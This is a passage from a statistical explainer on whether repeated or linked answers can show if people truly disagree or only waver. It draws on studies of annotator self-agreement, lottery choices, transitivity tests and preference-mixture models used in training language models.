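These two values are the extremes. Since m(z) lies between −1 and +1, m(z)⁴ is never larger than m(z)², so its average cannot exceed 0.6, and it reaches 0.6 only if everyone is either perfectly firm or evenly balanced. The average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average, so the average of m(z)⁴ cannot fall below 0.36, and it equals 0.36 only if everyone is equally firm. If the company found a value in between, such as 0.45, many different populations would fit.

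Even with four answers from each person, the company can't be sure about any individual. Of the 650 people in the first company who gave the same answer every time, about 50 were choosing at random, and their answers matched by chance.

The general rule follows from the probabilities for a single person. If an employee ticks the seaside with probability p, the probability that she ticks it k times in t answers is

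C(t, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵗ⁻ᵏ

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to arrange k seaside ticks among t answers. When we multiply this expression out, it contains powers of p up to pᵗ and none higher. Averaging over the staff turns each power into a population average: the average of p, the average of p², and so on up to the average of pᵗ. Statisticians call these averages the first t moments of the distribution of p. Two populations with the same first t moments will produce the same data, however many people the company surveys. The data do reveal each of these moments, since the average of p², for example, is the share of people who tick the seaside both times when asked twice. Since m(z) is 2p − 1, all of this holds for the moments of m(z) as well.

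Tian, Kong and Valiant studied how to recover such a distribution from a few answers per person in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017). In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019), Vinayak, Kong and colleagues analysed a standard method, which picks the distribution that makes the observed answers most probable. They measured its error by how far, on average, people would have to move along the scale from 0 to 1 to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. They proved that with many people and few answers from each, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of answers per person, and that no other method can improve on that rate. A company that already has many respondents will therefore learn more about the shape of their disagreement by asking each of them more often than by recruiting others.

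### Why repeats do not explain wavering

Suppose an employee ticks the seaside twice and the mountains twice. She may be indifferent and toss a coin. She may be unable to compare the trips and toss a coin because she has to tick a box. Or she may have a clear preference each time, but one that depends on the weather. If in each case she has an even chance of ticking either box every time, any particular sequence of t answers has probability (1/2)ᵗ in all three cases, so even asking her a hundred times would not distinguish them.

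In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, this is because the distribution of a person's forced choices depends only on m(z). The probability that she has no strict preference, a(z), does not affect it except by limiting how large m(z) can be. That limit still provides some information about the non-strict share. Since τ ≤ 1 − α − μ², it follows that

α ≤ 1 − τ − μ²

With an even count and a τ of 0.6, at most 40% of responses can lack a strict preference, whereas the even count alone would allow 100%. If four answers show that everyone chooses a favourite about 89% of the time, the limit falls to about 23%, because a person whose average answer is 0.775 must have a strict preference on at least 77.5% of occasions. In either case, α could also be 0, and noise could explain every changed answer.

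A changed answer does not by itself show that a person is indifferent. In a 1959 experimental study that Dohmen and Gerasimou quote, Davidson and Marschak considered the rule that a person who chooses a over b and soon afterwards b over a is indifferent between them. They warned that this rule would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Dohmen and Gerasimou list six other explanations that researchers commonly give for changed answers, including errors, incomplete preferences, limited attention and a deliberate wish to randomise. In their own experiment, about a quarter of participants made all 75 decisions as if they were following a consistent ranking, and roughly half of these appeared to be indifferent between at least two lotteries. Dohmen and Gerasimou inferred this indifference from how each person's choices from different menus fitted together, and could not have inferred it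 from the repeated questions alone.

### How stable answers are in practice

Researchers rarely collect the data needed for these calculations. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Researchers who explained why they had collected repeats usually mentioned quality control or annotator consistency.

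For their own experiment, they took 50 items from each of four existing datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had often disagreed. New annotators judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, and whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the fourth task, they decided whether an expression referred to something. Thirty people began the work, and the results come from the 16 who completed every task twice, with two weeks in between. The table converts the reported rates of agreement into disagreement:

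| Task | Number of labels | Disagreement between people | Disagreement with oneself | Gap in percentage points | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 | – |
| Entailment | 3 | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 | – |
| Reference | 2 | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 | 0.09 |

Over all four tasks, annotators changed about a quarter of their answers. The τ values for the two tasks with two labels are twice the gap, and they are low. An annotator disagreed with a colleague about offensive language only slightly more often than with her own answers from two weeks earlier, so lasting differences between annotators account for about a fifth of the disagreement between them. A developer who saw only the disagreement between people might have built separate models for annotators with different standards of offence, and those models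 would mostly have learned noise or a lack of preference.

With three labels, τ is not defined because answers cannot be coded as +1 and −1. The gap still measures lasting differences between people, and equals the variance between them in how likely they are to use a given label, summed over the three labels. The gap was largest in the entailment task, which many researchers would regard as a matter of fact, and smaller in the judgments of offence and sentiment.

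These averages may conceal individual items on which people firmly disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues sorted the items into four groups by whether people's agreement with each other and with themselves was high or low. About 18% of the items on offensive language combined low agreement between people with high agreement with oneself, the pattern of a firm split, though with 16 annotators per item, some of these will be there by chance. To check what the groups meant, two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed, and their final labels did not predict either kind of agreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that annotators waver, but it does not confirm that experts would recognise items with stable disagreement as subjective.

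The kidney choices of Boerstler and colleagues look quite different. They analysed 52 participants in their larger study, who each saw every repeated pair up to 20 times. For each participant and pair, they calculated stability, the share of answers that matched the participant's more frequent choice. The lowest possible stability is 50%, and 100% means the participant always made the same choice.

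They did not calculate τ, but their figures allow an approximation. If a participant's stability is s, the size of her average answer is 2s − 1. For the most evenly divided pair, one patient received 52.9% of the choices, and stability averaged 86.4% with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points. The average squared answer is then

(2 × 0.864 − 1)² + 4 × 0.144² ≈ 0.61

Subtracting μ² barely changes the result, since μ is only about 0.06. The result is slightly too high, because even someone who answers by tossing a coin will choose one patient more often than the other in a limited number of answers. Correcting for this gives a τ of about 0.6. The same method gives roughly 0.5 and 0.45 for the other two divisive pairs.

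Stability measures how often a person makes her usual choice, not how often two of her answers agree. Someone who makes her usual choice nine times in ten will give different answers on about 18% of pairs of occasions, since either answer can be the exception. The kidney participants' average stability was 86.4%, but on the measure used for the annotators, they disagreed with themselves about 20% of the time, not much less than the annotators' 25%. Their τ is far higher mainly because they disagreed with one another 50% of the time.

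The most evenly divided kidney pair thus matches the worked example, with an even split and a τ of about 0.6, and the spread of stability gives some idea of what kind of population produced it. If 60% of participants had been perfectly firm and 40% had tossed coins, their stabilities after 20 answers would have had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If everyone had chosen a favourite 89% of the time, it would have been about 7. The reported 14.4 is between the two, so participants probably varied in firmness without forming two distinct groups. With every participant's answers, an analyst could estimate the fourth moment and check this directly.

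Boerstler and colleagues also looked at why participants changed their answers. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as the years of life a transplant would add, and used the weights to score each patient. Participants changed their answers more often when their scores for the two patients were close. This would happen if people made more errors in close cases, but the researchers point out that people might also be indifferent between patients with similar scores. The study had few participants, who were mostly American and had nothing at stake. Another 30 of the 82 people recruited gave too few answers to be included. Doctors or real patients might change their answers more or less often.

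Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgments in data collected to train AI models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its responses. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people rate AI responses from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases where one person rated the same response to the same prompt at least twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

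We can't calculate τ from these 44 cases. They are ratings rather than choices, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept a case only if the scores differed by 15 points or more, so the cases don't show how often people gave similar scores twice. Their broader counts of pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person don't settle the matter either, because the counts differ widely. One table lists 683 such pairs in PRISM, of which 20% had scores at least 15 points apart, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs and puts the share at 55%.

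Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no opinion to report, and another 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were almost unrelated. The researchers relied on their own judgment as well as the ratings to classify the cases. They counted all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they could think of no real preference that anyone might have about such content. They concede that someone with no attitude and someone with a very unstable one may behave identically.

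In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. No one rated an identical prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these comparisons. They attribute the differences to the wording, but without identical repeats we can't tell how many would have appeared even with the same wording. Their most striking result is that leaving out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Here they measure inconsistency differently, by how widely a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme. Someone who sees large differences between those prompts would count as inconsistent even if she rated each prompt the same way every time she saw it.

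A researcher with access to all the identical repeats in PRISM, including those with similar scores, could do better. The covariance identity also holds for ratings if a person's two ratings are independent given her type. The covariance between first and second ratings of the same response would then equal the variance between people in their average rating. Dividing that covariance by the total variance of the ratings would give the share of disagreement that lasts.

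## Check whether repeated answers mislead

When we calculate τ from two forms, we assume that an employee's answers are independent once we know her type. But her first answer can influence her second. If she could not choose between the trips, she may remember which one she ticked and tick it again, or tick the other one to balance her answers.

To see what this does to the result, let m₁(z) and m₂(z) be the average answers of a person of type z on the first and second forms, where her type covers only what was true of her before she saw either form. The covariance then has two parts:

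Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Cov(m₁(z), m₂(z)) + average of Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | z)

If people's averages stay the same, the first part equals τ. The second part is the covariance between two answers from people of the same type, which is zero only if the answers are independent.

### Which way the errors go

Suppose that none of the 1,000 employees has a preference and all toss a coin on the first form. On the second form, 600 repeat their earlier tick, from memory or to appear consistent. The other 400 toss again, and about 200 of them change their answer. Self-disagreement is then 20%, which gives a τ of 0.6, as in the earlier example, but the true value is 0. More forms would not expose the mistake, because employees who keep repeating a random first tick give the same answers as firm supporters.

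Deliberate alternation has the opposite effect. If every employee changes their answer on the second form, the covariance is −1. Since τ can't be negative, a clearly negative result shows that the answers were not independent. A slightly negative result could be due to chance. If 1,000 employees chose by tossing coins, about 500 would change their answer, typically give or take 16, so 550 changes, or a covariance of −0.1, would be hard to explain by chance. But if only a minority alternate, employees who firmly prefer one trip can outweigh them, and the estimate will be positive but too low.

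Real changes of mind also lower the estimate. If every employee has a firm preference on both days but 200 of them switch sides in between, the formula again gives 0.6, although τ was 1 each time. The same count of 200 changes can therefore come from very different companies, all with an even split on both forms:

| The staff | True τ | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| 600 firm supporters, 400 who toss a new coin each time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
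| Nobody has a preference, but 600 repeat their first tick | 0 | 0.6 |
| 800 firm supporters, 200 without a preference who alternate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everyone is firm on each day, but 200 switch sides in between | 1 on each day | 0.6 |

### People who switch on purpose

Alternation is common when people know that a question will come back. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between lotteries that paid tokens worth five cents each. Each lottery had four equally likely prizes. In some questions one option was plainly better, such as 85 tokens for certain against a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96. The four hard questions had no obvious winner. In one of them, the choice was between a lottery that paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and one that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

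The students first met each question several times with others in between, and nobody told them about the repeats. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after an announcement that this would happen. The table gives the share of students who changed their answer at least once in three repeats:

| Type of question | Repeats spread out | Announced repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
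| Hard | 90% | 70% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% |
| One lottery at least as good on every count | 6% | 0% |

These figures cover all questions of a type. On each hard question, 39% to 51% of students changed their answer when the repeats were spread out, and 33% to 48% did when the repeats came in a row.

Close values do not explain the pattern. Only 6% of students switched in one of the easiest questions, where the lotteries' average payouts differed by half a token, while 39% switched in one of the hard questions, where the difference was 7.25 tokens. Si (2026) similarly argues in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that when health insurance plans differ in price, services covered and choice of doctors, people may choose inconsistently because the plans are hard to compare, even if one is much better.

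At the end of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students why they had given different answers to consecutive repeats of a question. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the replies. Of the 52 students who switched and whose replies both assistants sorted the same way, 41 said they had switched deliberately, six had changed their minds and one was indifferent. Nobody reported a mistake. Most of those who switched deliberately mentioned hedging, variety or the different risks of the lotteries. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

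Hedging is a puzzling reason, because the students were paid for only one randomly drawn round. Spreading their choices could not give them a share of both lotteries, only a chance of getting one or the other. Agranov and Ortoleva explain the hedging with a model in which a person has several utility functions and judges each option by the function least favourable to it. For example, the employee who has no settled weight w for rest values the seaside at 1 + 4w and the mountains at 5 − 4w, so either trip could be worth barely more than 1. A coin toss between them has an expected score of 3 at every weight. If she is cautious, she will prefer the coin toss to either trip.

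In one of the spread-out rounds for each question, students could give up a token to let the computer choose at random. Of these students, 29% did so at least once, mostly on hard questions. Researchers have used this willingness to give something up for a random choice as a test of incomparability.

Deliberate mixing can lower the estimate of τ considerably. Someone who always splits her three answers two to one disagrees with herself in two of the three possible pairs of answers, whereas a coin tosser does so in half of them on average. If she is equally likely to favour either option, her answers have a covariance of −1/3, which pulls the estimate below the true τ. In the lottery question with prizes of 10, 10, 90 or 90, 45% of students varied their answers. Each of them disagreed with herself in two pairs out of three, so self-disagreement was 30% across all students, and the estimate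 of τ can be at most 0.4. If many of those who varied their answers were deliberately mixing, the true τ was higher.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomisation was the main cause of the switching. Their strongest evidence is that 61% of students switched under both arrangements but never chose a plainly worse lottery. Another 23% switched only when the repeats were spread out, as we would expect if their tastes or errors varied over time. The conclusion depends on a person's tastes not fluctuating between a question and its immediate repeat, and they acknowledge that their data cannot rule out such fluctuations. The students' explanations support the conclusion but concern only the repeats in a row.

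The company plans to leave weeks between its forms, so it matters whether the same motive operates when repeats are far apart. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 students in 2023 and found similar rates of switching, 84% with distant repeats and 65% with repeats in a row. But students who switched on a given hard question under one arrangement were not detectably more likely to switch on it under the other. Agranov and Ortoleva had found a weak link, which the new estimate is too imprecise to contradict, but neither study shows that one motive explains most of the switching under both arrangements. The link is much stronger when all the questions are analysed together, though some of it must arise because hard questions make people switch under either arrangement.

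Adamo and Coricelli also recorded how far each student's mouse strayed from a straight path to the chosen lottery, a common measure of wavering. When a question was repeated in a row, the paths became much straighter after the first answer, as if students were carrying out a plan. When the repeats were far apart, the paths stayed as curved as before. Adamo and Coricelli take this as a sign that people balance later choices against earlier ones. But people may instead consider the question afresh each time, in which case their answers might well be independent. We can't tell which reading is right from mouse paths alone, because balancing concerns which option people pick after an earlier choice.

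About a quarter of the students in the new study also changed their answer when a question with one plainly better lottery was repeated far apart, but none did when it was repeated in a row. Spacing out the repeats therefore makes planned alternation less likely but leaves more room for lapses of attention.

### The dispute over independent draws

Repeats can also depend on one another without any plan. Psychologists have debated this in work on transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober assume that a person's ranking can vary from moment to moment, as in a random utility model. Their example is an academic who meets a student at whichever of three venues is nearest to the room where she has just taught. Her Monday, Wednesday and Friday classes are in three different buildings.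 Over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times out of three. Her pooled choices form a cycle, although on each day she ranks the venues by distance.

Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test for such choices treats a person's repeated answers as independent draws, so they put other questions between the repeats. In their experiment, 18 people each made 800 choices in one session, including 20 for each pair of gambles. The academic's answers would not be independent if the student asked her twice on one Monday, because both would depend on the same classroom.

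Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replied that researchers should test independence, since filler questions do not guarantee it. He began with an experiment in which 327 people saw ten pairs of gambles twice, each time choosing between a safer gamble and a riskier one. For one pair, 181 people took the safer gamble both times, 75 took the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. If all the answers had been independent draws from one common pool, about 146 people would have switched. The other nine pairs gave similar results.

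This finding concerns a different kind of independence from the one the company needs. Knowing one of a person's answers helps to predict her next because people differ, and τ measures this dependence as a covariance, which is about 0.46 for this pair. In Birnbaum's preferred model, 72% of people truly prefer the safer gamble, the rest truly prefer the riskier one, and everyone picks the wrong gamble 12% of the time. Without these errors, τ would be about 0.81. The model fits well, but it assumes that everyone has a strict preference, so the fit can't show that nobody was undecided.

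Birnbaum's evidence about individuals is more relevant to the company. In data from Regenwetter and colleagues, he compared every pair of rounds answered by the same person. For 15 of the 18 participants, two rounds tended to agree less the further apart they were, which would be very unlikely if each person's answers were independent draws with fixed probabilities. In another experiment, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two rounds and later followed the reverse ranking perfectly. Such people have a firm preference at each moment, but a covariance between early and late answers would hide it.

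Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, turned the idea into a test for single participants. The test counts how many answers change between each pair of rounds and measures how much these counts vary. If a person's true preferences shift partway through, rounds on the same side of the shift will agree more closely than rounds on opposite sides.

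Regenwetter and four co-authors (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) defended the original analysis in *Reply*, using an older test that counts how often a person's answer to a question changes from one presentation to the next. If a person chooses a gamble with a fixed probability θ and her answers are independent, 20 presentations should produce 38θ(1 − θ) changes on average, or 9.5 if she is equally likely to pick either gamble. Cha and colleagues ran 540 such tests, 30 for each participant, and about 3% failed, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

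They also criticised Birnbaum's new tests. In simulations with independent answers, one test did not give false alarms at the stated rate, while the evidence against the other was less clear. Birnbaum had examined only one of three sets of gambles, and his results for individual participants did not recur in the other two.

Both sides may be partly right, because counting changes between neighbouring answers is a poor way to detect slow drift. Suppose the probability that a person picks one gamble climbs steadily from 30% to 70% over 20 presentations. She would change her answer about 9.0 times on average, compared with 9.5 if the probability stayed at 50%, and 20 answers are too few to detect that difference. The reply is good evidence against large failures of independence in that experiment, but it does not rule out the kind of gradual drift that Birnbaum's comparison of distant rounds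 suggests. The participants also finished in one session, whereas the company's employees will have weeks to change their minds.

A third form would let the company check for some of these problems. If answers are independent and people's averages do not change, employees should change their answers equally often between any two forms. More changes between the first and third forms than between consecutive ones would suggest drift. Fewer would suggest alternation, since a person who ticks the seaside, the mountains and then the seaside again gives the same answer on the first and third forms. But the check would miss people who keep repeating an arbitrary first tick.

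### Preselect a box at random

To detect arbitrary choices that employees then repeat, the company can give some randomly chosen employees a first form on which a computer has already ticked a box at random. Employees can leave the tick or move it. It is better not to use these employees for the repeats, because someone who accepts the preselected trip may also choose it again.

In a firm split, about half of the employees will find their favourite already ticked and leave it alone, and the others will move the tick. The same is true if 70% of the staff prefer the seaside, because the computer favours each trip equally often. Ordinary noise does not change the figure either, as long as people's errors are unrelated to the preselection. Undecided people, however, can be expected to leave the tick alone in most cases. If a share u of the staff is undecided and keeps the preselected option with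 probability k, then

share who keep it = (1 − u)/2 + uk

Suppose k is 90%. In a company with 600 firm supporters and 400 undecided employees per 1,000, 66% would keep the preselected trip. In a company where nobody had a preference, 90% would. You could not tell the two companies apart from repeated answers if 600 of every 1,000 employees in the second company stuck to their first tick.

Even without knowing k, the company can set a lower bound on u. Since k cannot exceed 1, u must be at least twice the share who keep the option, minus 1. If 66% keep it, at least 32% of the staff are undecided. The result can also contradict an estimate of τ. An even split with a τ of 0.6 limits the non-strict share to 40%, so at most 70% of employees should keep the preselected trip. If 85% keep it, and people with a preference are not overlooking the tick, the estimate of τ from the repeats is too high.

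The economist Michael Mandler has argued that people with incomplete preferences can have a good reason to keep the status quo. Suppose the employee who can't rank the seaside against either mountain trip holds a ticket for the mountains with a guide. She might swap it for the seaside, and then swap the seaside for the mountain trip without a guide, which she ranks below the trip she started with. This can't happen if she swaps only for something she strictly prefers to what she has.

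An indifferent employee runs no such risk, because swapping between equally good trips never leaves her worse off. But she also has no reason to move a tick, so a high share of kept defaults does not distinguish indifference from incomparability.

Employees may also keep the preselected trip because they did not read the form. If everyone has a firm preference but 20% of employees submit the form unread, 60% will keep the preselected trip. The company would expect the same 60% if everyone read the form and a quarter of the staff were undecided, with k at 90%. To tell these cases apart, it can add a question with an obvious answer, such as the seaside with or without a free breakfast, and preselect the trip without breakfast. Careless employees will leave that tick in place, while attentive ones will move it even if they cannot choose between the seaside and the mountains. Some attentive employees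 may take a preselected box as a recommendation from management, so the form should say that a computer picked it at random.

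## Link each person's answers to different questions

Many datasets contain no repeats but do record which answers came from the same person. A company has such data whenever it puts two questions on one form, even if nobody signs it. Suppose the form also asks whether next spring's day out should be a boat trip or a hike, and both questions split evenly:

| | Boat trip | Hike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
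| Seaside | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Mountains | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The four inner numbers don't fit employees with no preferences, even though the totals do. If every employee had tossed a separate coin for each question, we would expect about 250 employees in each cell.

### A lower limit on persistent disagreement

Let T be an employee's answer about the trip, with +1 for the seaside, and D her answer about the day out, with +1 for the boat. A person of type z has the average answers m(z) and h(z) to the two questions. The argument that Saravanan and colleagues use for repeats also works here, since it needs only that the two answers are independent given the type. In that case

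average of TD for type z = m(z) × h(z)

Averaging over the staff and subtracting the product of the two overall means gives

Cov(T, D) = Cov(m(z), h(z))

The covariance of the recorded answers therefore equals the covariance of the person-level averages. In the table, TD is +1 for the 900 employees who answer in the same direction and −1 for the 100 who answer in opposite directions, which gives an average of 0.8. Both overall means are 0, so the covariance is also 0.8.

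To get from this number to τ, we can use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a covariance never exceeds the product of the two variances:

Cov(m(z), h(z))² ≤ τ for the trip × τ for the day out

The left side is 0.64, so the product of τ for the trip and τ for the day out must be at least 0.64. Neither τ can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.64. They can't both be that low, and if they are equal, each is at least 0.8.

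The covariance also limits the non-strict share. Since h(z) lies between −1 and +1, the average of m(z) × h(z) is at most the average of |m(z)|, which is at most 1 − α. So at most 20% of the responses to either question can lack a strict preference.

A negative covariance would be just as informative. The company could have coded the hike as +1, which would have turned 0.8 into −0.8 without changing anyone's answer.

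### Why a zero covariance proves nothing

If the company finds 250 employees in each cell, the covariance is 0. The employees may all have answered by tossing coins, in which case τ is 0 for both questions. Or they may all have firm views on both questions, with views on the trip unrelated to views on the day out, in which case τ is 1 for both. Choosing a second question that people would probably answer for the same reasons as the first helps, but if the covariance is still 0, the company has learned nothing about τ.

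Linked answers to different questions can't set a useful upper limit on τ either, because whatever the forms contain, each employee might give the same answers if asked again. The 50 people who chose the seaside and the hike may have made a mistake, or they may like both swimming and walking. With the original table, τ for the trip can be anything from 0.64 to 1, and the company would have to repeat the question to narrow the range.

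### Moods and habits within one sitting

The undecided employee who keeps drawing a new weight for rest might draw one per form and use it for both answers. She might pick the seaside and the boat today, and the mountains and the hike next week. A staff of 1,000 such people could produce the table above, although their preferences don't differ in any lasting way. The calculation counts her mood as part of her type because it affected both answers. A lower limit from a single sitting therefore applies to preferences at that sitting.

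As with repeats, the company can deal with this by leaving a few weeks between the two questions. The delay also makes an employee less likely to tick the boat only because it goes with the seaside she has just chosen.

Habits can also link a person's answers. If each form places the seaside and the boat on the same side, 200 undecided employees who always tick the left-hand box add 0.2 to the covariance. Randomizing the left-right order separately for each question removes this effect on average.

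### Rankings of three options

An employee who ranks three trips makes three linked comparisons in one answer. For example, two companies might ask their staff to rank the seaside, a lake and the mountains. In the first, half the staff rank them in that order and half in reverse. In the second, all six possible orders are equally common.

| | Two opposite orders | All six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside above lake | 50% | 50% |
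| Lake above mountains | 50% | 50% |
| Seaside above mountains | 50% | 50% |
| Seaside first | 50% | 33% |
| Lake first | 0% | 33% |
| Mountains first | 50% | 33% |

People's first choices distinguish the two companies, and so would linking each person's answers to two of the comparisons, but no single comparison does. In the company with opposite orders, everyone who ranks the seaside above the lake also ranks the lake above the mountains. In the other company, only a third of those who rank the seaside above the lake do.

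Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, showed that if a population holds k different rankings and nobody makes errors, the number of linked comparisons an analyst needs from each person is log₂ k, rounded down, plus 1. Two are enough for two or three rankings, and three for four to seven, however many options people rank. The analyst still has to ask about many different groups of pairs and know how common each pattern of answers is.

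First choices are less informative than whole rankings. Suppose half the staff rank four trips as seaside, mountains, city, spa, and the other half as mountains, seaside, spa, city. If the two halves swapped the order of their last two trips, the share of staff choosing each trip would stay the same for every menu. Nobody would choose the city or the spa from a menu that includes the seaside or the mountains, and the staff would still split evenly between the city and the spa if those were the only options. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) traces the general point to work by Peter Fishburn in 1998 and notes that choice frequencies do determine the distribution of preferences if the options are lotteries and everyone follows expected utility theory.

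If each person gives only one ranking, even complete rankings can't show whether different orders come from different people or from the same people changing their answers. The company with two opposite orders may have 500 employees who always hold one order and 500 who always hold the other, or 1,000 who switch between the two from week to week. All six orders may be equally common because there are six groups with firm preferences, or because everyone finds the trips equally good and fills in the form at random. To find out, the company would have to ask the same employees for a second ranking.

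### Binary comparisons and choices from three

Developers of language models face the same problem when each annotator judges only one pair of responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, asked whether such data could reveal how preferences vary across a population. They describe each response by known features, such as its relevance and style, and each person by a list of weights β. A person's score for a response is the weighted sum of its features, and the probability that she prefers one response to another is

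σ(difference between her scores), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and larger differences bring it closer to 0 or 100%. Now suppose half the population has the weights β and the other half −β. If a pair differs in score by x for one half, it differs by −x for the other. The overall frequency is

½ σ(x) + ½ σ(−x) = ½

This holds for every pair and any β, including β = 0, where nobody has a preference. Anonymous pairs therefore can't determine the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many people.

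Asking people to choose from three responses can tell these populations apart. Suppose the responses are long, medium and short, with length coded as 1, 0 and −1, and half the people give length a weight of +2 while the other half give it −2. In the three-option version of the model, the probability that a person chooses a response is proportional to e raised to its score, which is the person's weight times the response's length. The long and short responses then each get about 44% of all choices, and the medium one gets 12%. If everyone had a weight of 0, each response would get a third.

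For the general result, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012. One choice per person from at least three options determines the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people and three further conditions:

- The distribution does not have extremely heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The features of the options vary freely over some range around zero.
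- People's weights are unrelated to the features of the options they see.

Because of the condition on features, the company could not rely on one fixed set of three trips. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) covers rankings in which a person repeatedly picks from the remaining options by the same kind of rule. With two types of people and only three options, different populations can produce exactly the same rankings.

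The negative result for pairs also has limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, assumed the same kind of choice noise but only two types of people. They proved that anonymous pairwise choices among at least five options determine both types and their shares, except in a set of special cases with zero volume among all possible cases. Five options give ten pairwise frequencies for nine unknowns, while four options give only six frequencies for seven unknowns. The exceptions include two equal groups with opposite weights, which produce an even split on every pair. A population close to this case would produce nearly even splits, so the company might need an enormous sample to recognise it.

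Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea on simulated people with three artificial personalities. Two were exact opposites and made up 30% of the population each. Each simulated person made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy", following the model's own choice rule. A computer program then inferred the types and trained a language model for each. The table gives the accuracy with which the best-fitting model predicted each personality's choices:

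| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types inferred from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| True types known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices among three options improved predictions for the two opposite personalities by about 7 and 3 percentage points but slightly worsened them for the third. The improvement is in the direction the theorem suggests, but it is small compared with the gain from knowing the true types. The simulated people followed the assumed rule and never switched between personalities, so the experiment provides no evidence about how real annotators choose.

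### Inferring types from aggregate choices

Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, start from qualitative knowledge instead of a formula for choice noise. The analyst lists the possible types and notes which options each type might choose. A vegan, for example, never chooses an animal product. If p is the list of choice frequencies, π the list of type shares and M a table of how often each type chooses each option, then

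p = Mπ

Kops and colleagues prove that the type shares are generally recoverable if and only if the analyst can match each type with a different option that it might choose. This requires at least as many options as types. The shares therefore can't generally be recovered from an even split between the seaside and the mountains if the staff may include firm supporters of each trip and undecided people, because there are three types and only two options.

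One of their applications concerns incomplete preferences. Everyone shares the same ranking, but some people can't distinguish options that are close together and choose among them in some unknown way. Suppose a company offers its employees a better and a slightly worse hotel, and 75% choose the better one. Discerning employees always choose the better hotel, while undecided employees might choose either. Each type has its own matching option, so the condition holds.

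Even so, the company needs to know how the undecided choose. They make up 50% of the staff if they choose the worse hotel half the time, but 83% if they choose it 30% of the time. The proof shows that an analyst can solve p = Mπ for the type shares once she has the numbers in M, but she cannot get those numbers from the count. The model also treats indifference and incomparability alike.

Linked answers can fill this gap. Kops and colleagues show that choices on three occasions generally determine both the type shares and the numbers in M, provided that there are enough options, that type shares stay constant, and that each person's choices are independent given her type. Two occasions are not enough. The result relies on Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, which *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) had applied to many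 other models with hidden groups.

Two types and three two-option questions meet their condition, and here the calculation is short. With only two types, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality becomes an equality. If c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are the covariances between the three questions, and none is zero, then

τ for question 1 = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the company adds an evenly split question about swimming or climbing, which 75% of staff answer in the same direction as the trip question and 70% in the same direction as the question about the day out. The covariance is 0.8 between the trip and the day out, 0.5 between the trip and the new question, and 0.4 between the day out and the new question. The formula gives a τ of 1 for the trip and 0.64 for the day out, as if everyone had a firm view on the trip but answered the question about the day out against their type 10% of the time.

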